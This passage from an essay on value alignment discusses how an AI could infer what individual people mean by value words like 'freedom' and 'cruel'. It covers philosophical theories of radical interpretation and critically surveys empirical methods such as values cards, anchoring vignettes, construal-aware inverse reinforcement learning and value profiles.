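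Philosophers disagree about how much the constraints leave open. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* credits W.V. Quine with the thesis that no account of what someone means and believes can ever be uniquely correct. Lewis accepts two milder kinds of indeterminacy. First, the truth conditions of whole sentences don't determine what each word contributes. Second, when no interpretation satisfies every constraint, several compromises may be equally good. The confused desires of a compulsive thief may be such a case.

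He refuses to believe, however, that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still differ about Karl's beliefs, desires or truth conditions. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. This credo, as he calls it, is good advice to keep looking, but it gives a builder no reason to think that the constraints found so far are enough.

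### The most rational interpretation

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, describes the philosopher Robert Williams as a leading figure in this tradition today. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), Williams holds that the content of perception comes from function. The metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature because its function is to bend as the temperature changes, and our senses represent the world in roughly the same way. Beliefs need a different account because a mind that works perfectly can hold false ones. Williams holds that the correct interpretation of someone's beliefs and desires is the one that makes the person most rational. He therefore relies on facts about which beliefs and actions are justified, as well as physical facts.

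In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) uses this standard against "twisted" interpretations. Such an interpretation gives each of Sally's concepts a wildly wrong referent, but chooses these referents so that every whole thought keeps its truth conditions. Williams rejects it because the bizarre properties it assigns couldn't explain anything Sally observes, so it makes her out to be a worse reasoner than the ordinary interpretation does.

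Adam Pautz, a critic of Williams, thinks the correct interpretation should depend only on surface facts, such as a person's experiences, behaviour and the sentences they accept. Williams replies by imagining a creature that has all of these in common with a person but finds every response in an enormous lookup table. He thinks it would be "as dumb as a toaster". If he is right, an interpreter has to examine what happens inside a person as well as what the person does.

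Williams also thinks that when two people express their concepts with the same public word, this counts in favour of interpreting those concepts as having the same content. Ana and Ben would then have to use "freedom" quite differently before the best interpretation gave them different concepts. This is a reasonable safeguard against treating every quirk as a new meaning, though it could also hide differences that a builder needs to find.

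Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, pose a dilemma for anyone who defines belief and desire through rationality. Philosophers dispute whether a body of evidence can permit several rational conclusions. If it can, it is hard to see how rationality could determine a single interpretation. If it can't, the theory seems to lead an interpreter towards attributing the same beliefs to any two people with the same evidence, although such people often disagree.

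### Anti-Ana

Machine-learning researchers face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring what people want from what they do. The usual methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a mistake that someone keeps repeating looks like a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an AI can infer when it doesn't know how rational a person is, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

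They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner p, which contains all the person's rationality and biases, turns a reward function into a policy π, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation. The AI has to find the right pair among all those for which

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows π perfectly, so further observation adds nothing. Every reward function still fits π, because some planner ignores the reward function it is given and always produces π. They add, using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever the AI does, its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable result) would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function.

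Researchers usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and showed that this doesn't help. Take any planner p and define its opposite, −p, as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with the reverse, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

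−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

A person who pursues R rationally therefore behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite of R and always chooses the option they want least. The two descriptions are about equally simple, since adding a couple of minus signs turns a program for one into a program for the other.

Ana, for example, values w1, w2, w3 and w4 at 10, 2, 2 and 7, and chooses w1 because it has the highest value. Anti-Ana values them at −10, −2, −2 and −7 and chooses whatever has the lowest value, which is also w1. Without w1, both would choose w4. But an AI that thought it was helping anti-Ana would give her w2 or w3. Asking Ana what she wants wouldn't show which set of values she has, because her answers are part of her policy and anti-Ana would give the same ones.

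Some absurd pairs are also almost as simple as any pair can be. One combines a planner that always produces π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else. A program can construct either pair from π with a few short instructions, and it can obtain π from any rival pair by running the planner on the reward. If K is the length of the shortest program, then

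K(absurd pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c,

where c is the length of the extra instructions. The proof needs a "reasonable" programming language, in which c is small. Someone could design a language in which the true description of a person is the single digit 0, but only by knowing that description already.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible description of a person is probably much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify biases in numerical detail, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to reflect judgments about what counts as irrational, which vary between cultures and individuals. Even people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

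*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the result, compares it with a choice between two physical theories that make the same predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but a physicist can safely use either. An AI that acts on people's preferences cannot treat R and −R as interchangeable, because serving one means working against the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that interpreters need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. Some researchers have built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their models. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2019 conference submission as a promising first try at a more general method. It starts with a planner that makes only random errors,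 then adapts that planner to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. None of these methods contradicts the theorem, because each adds an assumption of the kind the theorem shows to be necessary.

Lewis's constraints already included such assumptions. Rationalization excludes anti-Ana, who never has a good reason for what she does. The reading on which Ana wants to do whatever she does satisfies rationalization, since she always succeeds, but charity about desires excludes it because we don't value each of our movements for its own sake. We could also exclude it by looking inside Ana's brain, which presumably predicts results and compares options.

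### June Ku's MetaEthical.AI

*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (Ku, 2019) outlines the most detailed formal proposal for inferring a person's meanings from their brain. Ku first published the proposal, MetaEthical.AI, as computer code with philosophical comments. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it.

Ku takes the idea of a causal model from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model represents how each part of a system depends on the others, so its user can work out what would happen if one part were changed. A causal model of Ana's brain therefore covers how her brain would respond to every possible input, including those it will never receive.

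The AI then looks for a *decision algorithm* that the brain implements. This describes the brain in terms of credences (degrees of belief) and preferences instead of nerve cells. An implementation map f assigns a decision state to each brain state, and it has to pass a strict test. The AI can let the brain run and then translate the result, or translate first and then let the algorithm run, and it must reach the same result either way. If B is the brain's next step from a state b, and D is the algorithm's next step, then

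f(B(b)) = D(f(b)).

A pocket calculator passes this test for addition. We get 5 whether we read 2 and 3 off its circuits and add them ourselves, or let the circuits run and read off the result.

Many algorithms could pass, so Ku adds further criteria for choosing the best. The algorithm should compress the brain's workings, describing them far more briefly than a list of every change of state. It should be probabilistically coherent, so that a brain that gives rain a 70% chance gives dry weather 30%. It should be instrumentally rational, choosing what best serves its preferences. It should also be ambitious, explaining as much as possible, because it could otherwise describe one reflex perfectly and ignore the rest of the person.

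Two of these criteria help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Anti-Ana is about as compact as Ana and matches the brain equally well, but she fails on instrumental rationality. The reading on which Ana wants only to do whatever she does is perfectly rational, but it contains no beliefs or plans. It would leave much of what happens in her brain unexplained, so it should do badly on ambition. Nobody can yet check this by running the procedure on a brain.

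The algorithm's symbols also need contents. Ku starts with sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds all other contents by combining them through logical and causal relations. Ku argues that a brain gains the ability to refer to outside things when it reasons in a certain way. Thoughts about "the cause of this and that sensory state" must explain its workings better than thoughts about the sensations alone. A symbol's meaning is its intension, the rule that determines what it refers to.

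Some value words can be defined well in terms of causes. Ana's concept of being free might cover situations where no other person causes someone's attempt to fail, while Ben's might cover those where the attempt would succeed. These rules give different results for the man who can't afford his fare, and an AI with complete models of both brains could discover the difference without asking Ana or Ben. It is harder to see how anyone would construct "dignity" from sensations and causes.

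The last step produces what Ku calls a person's rational utility function. Ku distinguishes preferences about what to do from higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. For instance, Emil might accept that he should take a kind of suffering more seriously once he understands it. Ku first tried to extract these higher-order preferences from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think brains are too messy for this. In the current version, the AI simulates all the ways Emil could continue from his present state and combines the utility functions he would end up with.

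A continuation counts for more if it is likely, if its decisions satisfy Emil's higher-order criteria well, and if it preserves his "agential identity", meaning that his values changed because of those criteria and not because of noise, bias or mere association. A continuation would count for a good deal if Emil changed his mind because he read what mocked children had written, but for little if he changed it only because he associated mockery with a teacher he disliked. After finding each person's rational utility function, Ku restates it in terms of things in the world and applies a social welfare function to the results.

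### Objections and Ku's replies

One reader expected the code to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute, such as the one that maps each brain to the values of its rational self. Ku replied that the only uncomputable part is Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure that Armstrong and Mindermann also use, and that a finite approximation could replace it. The rest is computable, though its complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

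Another reader thought the proposal unworkable in practice but possibly useful as an ideal. Ku also expects a real AI to rely on heuristics and ordinary data about people, but wants it to have an accurate concept of what it is approximating. That aim is sensible, but nobody can compute the ideal for even one person, so a builder couldn't measure how close an approximation is to it. Ku wrote automated tests for about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones. These tests can catch programming errors but can't show that the program would find anyone's values.

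A commenter objected to Ku's idea of distortion on more philosophical grounds, saying that one person's bias may be another's taste and that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that the person's own higher-order criteria don't govern, not a departure from a universal norm. Ku expects these criteria to overlap considerably among humans but differ subtly. Emil could therefore keep an unusual taste if his own criteria endorsed it.

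The answer works less well when the criteria have a dubious origin. Another commenter pointed out that competition for status makes some people want to keep their moral views fixed rather than reflect on them further. Ku replied that the procedure avoids such biases and follows only correct reasoning from a person's fundamental norms. But someone may hold a fundamental norm against reflection, and obeying it would not count as a distortion by Ku's definition, whatever the norm's origin.

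Ku similarly objects to a rival proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who would extrapolate by simulating whole people. Ku argues that this would also simulate all their biases, and that the simulated people might slowly go insane or turn into different people. Ku's own procedure also simulates people's continuations, so it may have the same problems unless agential identity can filter out such cases.

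A commenter also objected that a brain's structure can't by itself determine what someone wants, giving the example of a thermostat whose metal spring opens and closes a switch. We can't tell the thermostat's goal until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that an intension doesn't depend on the outside world, although what it picks out does.

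Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, draws a similar distinction using the example of Pierre, who has heard of a pretty city called "Londres". The city is London, but if Pierre's surroundings had been different, the city he had heard of could have been Bristol, with no change in his psychology. An AI trying to take Pierre there would need to examine his psychology to learn what he hoped to see, and his surroundings to learn which city to take him to.

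This reply can also cover some people who rely on others for the meaning of a word. Burge's patient and his double have identical brains but live in communities that use "arthritis" differently. Ku could give them one shared intension, such as "the disease that people here call arthritis", which picks out different conditions in the two communities. The same approach would work for Emil if he says he opposes whatever is cruel.

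The commenter with the thermostat had a deeper worry that a being able to predict every particle in a brain would not need to talk about beliefs and desires. Whether such talk gives a better explanation would therefore depend on who wants the explanation. The commenter would want to ask such a being to apply people's own standards for ascribing beliefs and desires when modelling them. Ku had answered a related doubt by saying that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right role. The interpretation then doesn't depend on what the being finds useful, but someone still has to define the right role, and Ku defines it in MetaEthical.AI.

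An AI has to interpret Ana before it can know what her standards are, so it can't simply start from each person's own standards, even though that sounds fairer. It could make a tentative interpretation, work out her standards from it, reinterpret her by those standards, and repeat until the result stopped changing. Lewis describes a similar procedure of successive approximation. But the AI might reach a different result from a different starting point, and Ana's standards may shift with the way it presents a question.

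### Confused people and unusual people

Charity helps an interpreter choose between readings, but it may favour the wrong one when a person is confused or unusual. The philosopher Adrian Piper, discussing Lewis's problem in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*, asks whether we ever understand other people on their own terms or always fit them to our own preconceptions.

Suppose another parent, Greta, judges 100 punishments. She calls them cruel whenever they make a child suffer needlessly, except in three cases. An interpreter can treat the exceptions as slips, or can decide that Greta uses "cruel" with a special meaning that leaves them out. A preference for coherence favours the special meaning, because Greta then never contradicts herself. An interpreter who always followed this preference would treat every inconsistency as a difference of meaning and never find that anyone was confused.

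Compression provides a partial check. To treat three of the 100 judgments as slips, the AI has to record which three of them were slips, and this takes about 17 bits because there are 161,700 possibilities. If all three involve mockery, the clause "except mockery" may take fewer bits, and in that case the special meaning is the better explanation. If they have nothing in common, a definition that lists them one by one takes at least as many bits as the record of slips. Compression then doesn't support the special meaning, and the result depends on how heavily the procedure weighs coherence.

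In a discussion of consciousness, Ku uses a moderate form of charity. If we can interpret someone as either often speaking the truth or nearly always speaking falsely, we need a compelling reason to choose the second. Three slips in 100 judgments are compatible with this rule, so it wouldn't lead us to reinterpret them as correct.

Different versions of charity treat unusual values differently. Lewis's 1974 version attributes approximately our own basic values to Karl, so it would count against the conclusion that Dennis really wants to own the world for its own sake. Ku's criteria for matching an algorithm to a brain require coherence and effective action but not shared values, so at that stage they would allow the interpretation that Dennis has this wish.

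Lewis later decided that he had stated the problem too individualistically. In the 1983 postscripts, he interprets Karl by whichever scheme works best for Karl's kind as a whole, even if it fits Karl badly. He compares Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. A hardware state that normally means the calculator has stored a particular number means the same in a defective machine, even though it no longer has its usual effects. An interpreter can therefore recognise a malfunction. Karl could desire fame even if the best interpretation of him alone would give him no such desire.

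The drawback is that this approach interprets an unusual person's brain states by the roles they play in most people. If a brain state is the concept of non-interference in most people, it would count as that concept in Chen too, even if it plays the role of a concept of self-rule in him. Lewis grants that humans might differ so much in their hardware that Karl's kind contains only Karl, in which case the correction would make little difference.

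Ku matches an algorithm to each brain separately, which preserves Chen's concept if it is unusual but makes it harder to find that he has the usual concept and misapplies it. A builder could use both approaches and look closely at the people for whom they give different results. When several interpretations are still possible, Lewis suggests that we may credit a person only with what those interpretations share. If Chen opposes censorship under every interpretation, but the meaning he gives "freedom" varies between them, an AI could avoid censoring newspapers and ask him what he means by the word.

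## Finding a person's meanings by asking and testing

If an AI asks Chen what he means by "freedom", he will probably give a definition, which is a poor guide to how he would apply the word. Researchers have therefore tried less direct methods. Some ask people what they look for when they make a choice, or have them all rate the same invented characters. Others infer what people have in mind from the routes they take, or train models on people's past judgments. These methods don't require a complete causal model of anyone's brain, so we can judge them by their results.

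### Values cards

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, replace value words with descriptions of what people attend to. They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that a value is a criterion people use in choosing that isn't merely a means to something else. If you are picking a restaurant where you can catch up with an old friend, you want one that is open and suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something you care about for its own sake.

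A values card lists several such criteria that a person uses together, under a title and a short summary. People who all say they value honesty can have different cards. One card is about matching your claims to the evidence and admitting the limits of your methods. Another is about choosing words the listener won't misread and inviting them to share their own view. A third is about speaking in a way that feels true to yourself, even when that is risky. Cards for Ana and Ben would record what they look for when they judge a new law. Ana might look for people the law would stop from doing something, and Ben for things people can't do now but could do under the law. A builder could see the difference without asking either of them to define "freedom".

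A chatbot built on GPT-4 conducts the interviews. In the trial, participants picked one of three hypothetical questions to ChatGPT, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, or someone who wants to know what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The chatbot then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing lay behind it, or ask for a story about a time they had lived by that value. If they had no such story, it could ask about someone they admired. 97% of participants arrived at a card this way, including some who began with "Abortion is murder".

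The published transcript of one interview gives some reason for caution. The participant opposed abortion on religious grounds, then recalled being scared and worried when she thought she was pregnant. She said she now thinks of how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed. It then drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", which lists "feelings of loyalty and blessing" that she hadn't mentioned and omits her point about how others would feel. Participants can edit their cards, but accepting a plausible draft is easier than noticing what is missing. The card also lists actions that align with the user's religious beliefs without specifying which ones, so Klingefjord and colleagues' claim that the criteria on a card are never nebulous or ambiguous is too strong.

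Hundreds of interviews produce many cards that differ in wording but not much in content, so the duplicates have to be identified. A program first compares the criteria on each new card with those on a pool of standard cards, ignoring the titles, so two cards don't match just because both are headed "Honesty". A language model then judges whether any of the similar cards expresses the same value. Its instructions say to match two cards only if someone following one would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other, and the author of each would feel that the other fully captures what they care about. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the standard card and says how well it fits. Otherwise the new card joins the pool.

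So the language model decides that two cards are the same, and the participant can object. This is a limited safeguard, because participants see the standard card before their own and can't compare the two. Afterwards, 95% felt that the standard card represented them well, but people may accept a card that blurs a distinction they would have cared about if anyone had pointed it out. Two people can also each find a standard card close enough even though neither would accept the other's card. For example, someone who values doubting their own methods and someone who values not misleading a listener might both accept a card about speaking carefully. Giving borderline cases to people who share a card would be a better check. If Ana and Ben had ended up with the same card, asking them about the man who can't afford the fare would separate them again.

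Klingefjord and colleagues then link the cards into a "moral graph." Participants judge whether one card is "wiser" than another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. A card is wiser if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other one, because it clarifies what mattered in the other or balances that against further concerns. Each participant reads three stories, written by GPT-4, about people who move from one card to another, and says whether each person became wiser. If a majority agree, the link enters the graph. PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, then finds the leading cards for each context. It counts indirect support, so if one participant puts card A above card B and another puts D above A, both judgments help D.

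The 500 participants matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation, and took a median of 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct cards and 100 links, with only one small cycle. About 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought their own card was placed fairly. Klingefjord and colleagues take the fairness result to show that people endorsed the wiser card ahead of their own. But people can think a result is fair and still disagree with it, as losing voters often do. The links are also open to doubt because GPT-4 writes each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Showing other participants a story about the opposite change would reveal how much of the agreement comes from the storytelling.

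The trial also tested whether cards apply beyond the question that prompted them. Participants saw cards from all three scenarios and chose those that would be wise to use in their own. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other two. This could mean that the cards generalise well, but the program had selected cards similar to the participant's own, which would reduce any difference. Also, if a card about abortion suits a question about homework equally well, it may be too general to settle either question.

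A builder who wants to know what each person means would find the cards more useful than the graph. The graph ranks cards but doesn't record how much each person cares about them. If most participants thought Ben's sense of freedom was wiser than Ana's, an AI following the graph would act on Ben's.

### Anchoring vignettes

People who understand a question in the same way may still use its answer scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) addresses this problem for concepts, such as freedom, that researchers can best define by example. It quotes the economist Amartya Sen on two Indian states. People in Kerala live longest but report the most illness, while people in Bihar die younger, have very poor medical facilities and report the least illness. A researcher who relied on these reports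 would conclude that Bihar was healthier than Kerala.

King and colleagues have people rate several fictional characters as well as themselves. To measure political efficacy, they ask respondents how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, on a scale from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"). Respondents then answer the same question about five characters who lack clean drinking water. For example, Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition. Jane thinks it would be futile to vote for the opposition, because the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. The characters' situations are the same for every respondent, so if two people rate Moses differently, they are using the scale differently.

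A simple correction replaces a person's self-rating with its position relative to the ratings they gave the characters. With two characters there are five positions: below the lower one, level with it, between the two, level with the higher one, and above it. With J characters there are 2J + 1. Suppose two respondents, Rosa and Wei, give these ratings.

| Respondent | Self | Moses | Jane | Corrected position |
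|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 (above Jane) |
| Wei | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 (between Moses and Jane) |

Wei claims more say than Rosa, but he also thinks that Moses has some say. Compared with the same two characters, Rosa has more.

In a similar case, described in Harvard University's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, people in China rated their own political efficacy higher than people in Mexico did, but adjusting the ratings with the vignettes reversed the order because the Chinese respondents had lower standards for what counted as efficacy. The data file *mexchn* contains valid answers from 371 people in China and 551 in Mexico.

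The correction assumes that people apply the scale to themselves as they apply it to the characters. Someone who feels inferior to the characters might need more influence before saying they have "a lot of say" than they would require of a character. It also assumes that everyone sees each character's situation in the same way, apart from random error. If some respondents thought of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections, they would be rating different things. King and colleagues acknowledge that their method corrects only for the answer scale and assumes that the question means the same to everyone.

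That assumption is in doubt for value words, but a builder can use the same technique to test it. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third person, Ivan, each rate how free two people are to travel, on a scale from 1 to 5. Nobody would stop the first person from traveling, but he can't afford the fare. The second can afford it but needs a permit, which officials always grant.

| Rater | Man who can't afford the fare | Woman who needs a permit |
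|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 |
| Ivan | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 5 |

Ana's ratings are both two points higher than Ivan's, so they may mean the same thing by "free" and differ only in how readily they give high scores. Ben ranks the cases in the opposite order, which no adjustment of the scale can explain. Ben and Ana probably don't disagree about the relevant facts, since the descriptions fix those, and they weren't asked which situation is better. Most likely, they mean different things by "free".

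One reversal could be a mistake, so a builder would need several pairs of cases. The builder would also have to suspect the two senses of "free" beforehand to write cases that distinguish them.

Each survey question usually needs five to seven characters. According to Harvard University's account, researchers can save money by giving the vignettes to only some respondents, which is enough to find systematic differences between groups. This approach wouldn't show how Ana's standards differ from those of others in her group.

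### Inferring concepts from choices

Some people won't sit through an interview or rate invented characters, so an AI may have only their choices to learn from. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) extends inverse reinforcement learning to infer how people understand a situation as well as what they want. A *construal* is the simplified picture of a situation that a person plans with. For example, a pedestrian may stand in a bike lane because their construal doesn't include bike lanes. An observer who assumed everyone notices the lane might conclude that the pedestrian wanted to be hit by a bicycle.

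The usual method looks for the preferences R that best explain a person's path. Rane and colleagues look for the best combination of preferences and a construal C:

P(R, C | path) ∝ P(path | R, C) · P(R, C).

The second-to-last term is how likely a person with those preferences and that construal would be to take the path. The last term is how likely that combination was before anyone saw the path.

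In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer may conclude that she likes it better.

The two methods can reach opposite conclusions, as in this example with made-up numbers. Suppose Alice makes three trips in different parts of the city. On two of them, the bakery is in a closed courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. On the third, the bakery is on the street and she goes there. Assume that on each trip she has a 95% chance of choosing the place she prefers among those she thinks she can reach.

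| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |

The usual method assumes that Alice knows about the buildings, so it compares only the two "yes" rows and gives a 95% probability that she prefers the restaurant. If all four rows were equally likely beforehand, the joint method gives a probability of about 90% that she prefers the bakery.

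Rane and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with three mazes. Each maze had two goals and several obstacles with notches that walkers could pass through. Some simulated walkers used the notches, while others treated each obstacle as solid. In the difficult case, a walker who didn't understand notches could reach the preferred goal in only one of the three mazes. The joint method correctly inferred which goal the walker preferred, while the usual method inferred the other goal with high confidence. The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal they preferred. People's answers were much closer to the joint method's than to the usual method's.

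The paper also gives an upper limit on how much worse an AI can do if it ignores construals:

gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · d,

where γ is how much the next step counts relative to the present one, R_max is the largest possible reward, and d is the largest difference between what the person expects an action to do and what it does. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit is 90d. But total reward then lies between −10 and 10, so the gap can't exceed 20 anyway, and the formula tells us nothing new unless d is below about 0.22. Mistaking a notch for a wall gives d = 2, if walking into a notch always works. The simulations are therefore better evidence of the danger than the formula.

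Alice's mistake isn't about the meaning of a word. If someone told her that the building was unlocked, she would go to the bakery. What the paper calls a difference in concepts is, in her case, a difference in belief or attention, and its model doesn't include words at all. A builder could add a third unknown, M, for what a person's words mean, and use the person's remarks as evidence:

P(R, C, M | path, remarks) ∝ P(path | R, C) · P(remarks | R, C, M) · P(R, C, M).

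This would use one calculation for both Faye's vote on the bus scheme and her remark that the scheme made people freer. It would also bring back the indeterminacy of interpretation, which is mostly absent from the mazes because they have only two goals and two ways to understand a notch.

*Concept Alignment*, a later position paper by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), argues that people and AI systems must align the concepts they use to understand the world before they can attempt to align values. It suggests using tools that cognitive scientists and AI researchers are already developing. The word "before" seems too strong, because the 2023 model learned Alice's construal and her preferences at the same time, from the same trips. For a word like "cruel", much of the evidence for the concept will come from judgments that also express people's values.

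### Predicting one person's judgments

A builder could also try to predict what people will say, without trying to work out what they have in mind. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values that would explain them. A second model reads this "value profile" and predicts the person's other ratings. The researchers used six datasets, on topics such as political opinions, toxicity and hate speech, and relied mainly on the four largest, which have roughly 40 to 400 ratings per rater.

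To find out how much a profile leaves out, they compared it with the ratings it came from. If "error" is the average penalty for inaccurate predictions, the share of useful information that a profile keeps is

(error with nothing − error with profile) / (error with nothing − error with ratings).

For example, if the second model's error is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.90 with their ratings and 0.92 with the profile, the profile keeps 80% of the information in the ratings. The best profiles kept more than 70% in all four large datasets. This doesn't mean that they explained 70% of the differences between people, since even the full ratings remove only a tenth of the error in the made-up example.

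Demographic data helped little, except on the political survey, where party allegiance predicted many answers. Grouping people by profile worked better. For toxicity and political opinions, assigning each person to one of eight profiles gave predictions about as good as those from individual profiles. A builder might then need only enough answers from Ana to place her in the right group. Grouping lost more information for hate speech and moral judgments.

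A profile can predict someone's answers without separating meaning from values. Suppose Emil always says that mockery isn't cruel. A profile could describe him as someone who tolerates mockery, or as someone who uses "cruel" only for physical pain. Both descriptions predict his answers about what is cruel, but they imply different things about whether he wants teachers to mock children. The profile also contains value words, which the model reading the profile interprets in whatever sense it has learned. But Emil can read and correct his profile, which he couldn't do with a list of numerical weights.

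*Whose Values?* gets closer to what people mean by modelling which values each person sees in social media posts. It uses 32,370 annotations by 1,079 people, an average of thirty each. Someone can recognise that a post expresses respect for tradition without caring about tradition, so these annotations should depend less on the annotator's own priorities than answers about what they want would. They still depend on how the annotator reads the post, for example whether they take it as a joke. To learn what Ana means by "freedom", a builder would also have to ask her about laws and their effects, because recognising that a writer cares about freedom doesn't show which outcomes Ana would call free.

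### One meaning for everyone

By contrast, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* learns one grounding for each value, shared by everyone. It sorts people into groups and learns a set of weights for each group. Like the earlier study of train journeys, it assumes that people nearly agree on what values mean, and it gives medicine as an example. It adds that no one can interpret and compare people's value systems without a common grounding.

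The method asks each person the right questions. For every pair of possible behaviours, people say which is better overall and which is better by each value. Ana could say that one policy does more for freedom but that she prefers the other. Her answers about freedom would be evidence of what she means by it, and her overall preference would show how much weight she gives it. But the method fits a single grounding to everyone's answers about freedom, so any difference between Ana's answers and Ben's counts as error.

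The experiments couldn't show how much harm this does, because they used simulated people who shared a grounding by design. One set of 15 simulated firefighters differed only in how they weighed professionalism against saving lives at all costs. The 28 simulated drivers in the other experiment differed in how they weighed reaching their destination, safety and comfort. Although the drivers shared a grounding, the learned grounding for comfort reproduced only about 75% of their comparisons. The learning itself must have caused the shortfall, but a builder who saw that figure with real people might conclude that they meant different things by "comfort". Before blaming a low score on a difference in meaning, a builder would need to check whether each person's answers are consistent with one another.

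*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* suggests learning a separate grounding for each person as future work. If Ana has her own grounding G_A and weight k_A for freedom, freedom contributes k_A·G_A(e) to the worth of an outcome e. Doubling every score in G_A and halving k_A leaves this product unchanged, so her weight has no definite size until someone fixes the scale, for instance by giving the least free outcome a 0 and the freest a 1. The approach would also need many more answers from each person, because Ana's meaning could no longer be estimated from other people's answers. In the simulations, each firefighter already supplied 600 comparisons and each driver 800, half of them for testing, and the method then collected more during learning.

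### Costs, reach, and meaning versus weight

| Method | What it needs from each person | New cases it can cover | Does it separate meaning from weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values cards and moral graph | About 15 minutes | Situations to which a language model can apply the card | Partly: cards describe meanings, and links rank them without giving weights |
| Anchoring vignettes | Five to seven ratings per question | Only the same question and scale | No: they correct the use of the scale |
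| Joint inference of concepts and preferences | A few observed choices | Similar tasks with a known list of possible construals | No: it separates wants from beliefs about what is possible |
| Value profiles | Tens to hundreds of ratings | Other questions of the same kind | No |
| Personal value classifier | About thirty annotated posts | Other posts | Largely: it asks what a post expresses, not what the person wants |
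| Shared groundings | Hundreds of comparisons | Other behaviour in the same setting | Yes, but it gives everyone the same meaning |

The effort these methods require from people isn't strictly comparable. Fifteen minutes of a person's time may produce one card about one question, while 400 ratings may support predictions about thousands of comments. Most of the methods also use a language model to apply what they learn to new cases, so the results depend partly on how the model interprets value words.

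A builder could combine these methods. An interview like the one for values cards might show that some parents at Emil's school attend to bruises and others to whether a child is ashamed. The builder could then write short descriptions of punishments that differ in these ways and ask every parent about each one, "Is this cruel?" and "Should teachers be allowed to do it?" The second question avoids the word "cruel", as the question to Emil about mockery did. A third question, about the effects of each punishment, would help to tell differences in belief from differences in value. A model trained on the answers could predict Emil's views about other punishments, and the builder could test it on cases that he had judged but the model hadn't seen.

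Like barring a word, this works less well for "wrong", because "Is this wrong?" and "Should teachers be allowed to do it?" are nearly the same question.

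## Translating each person's values into shared outcomes, before or after reflection

Even if the builder has asked enough questions to know what Ana, Ben, Chen and Dan each mean by their value words, the AI still has to restate each person's values as scores for one list of outcomes before it can combine them. Ana judges outcomes by how little anyone interferes and Chen by how far communities govern themselves, and no rule can add one measure to the other.

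### From people's own terms to outcomes

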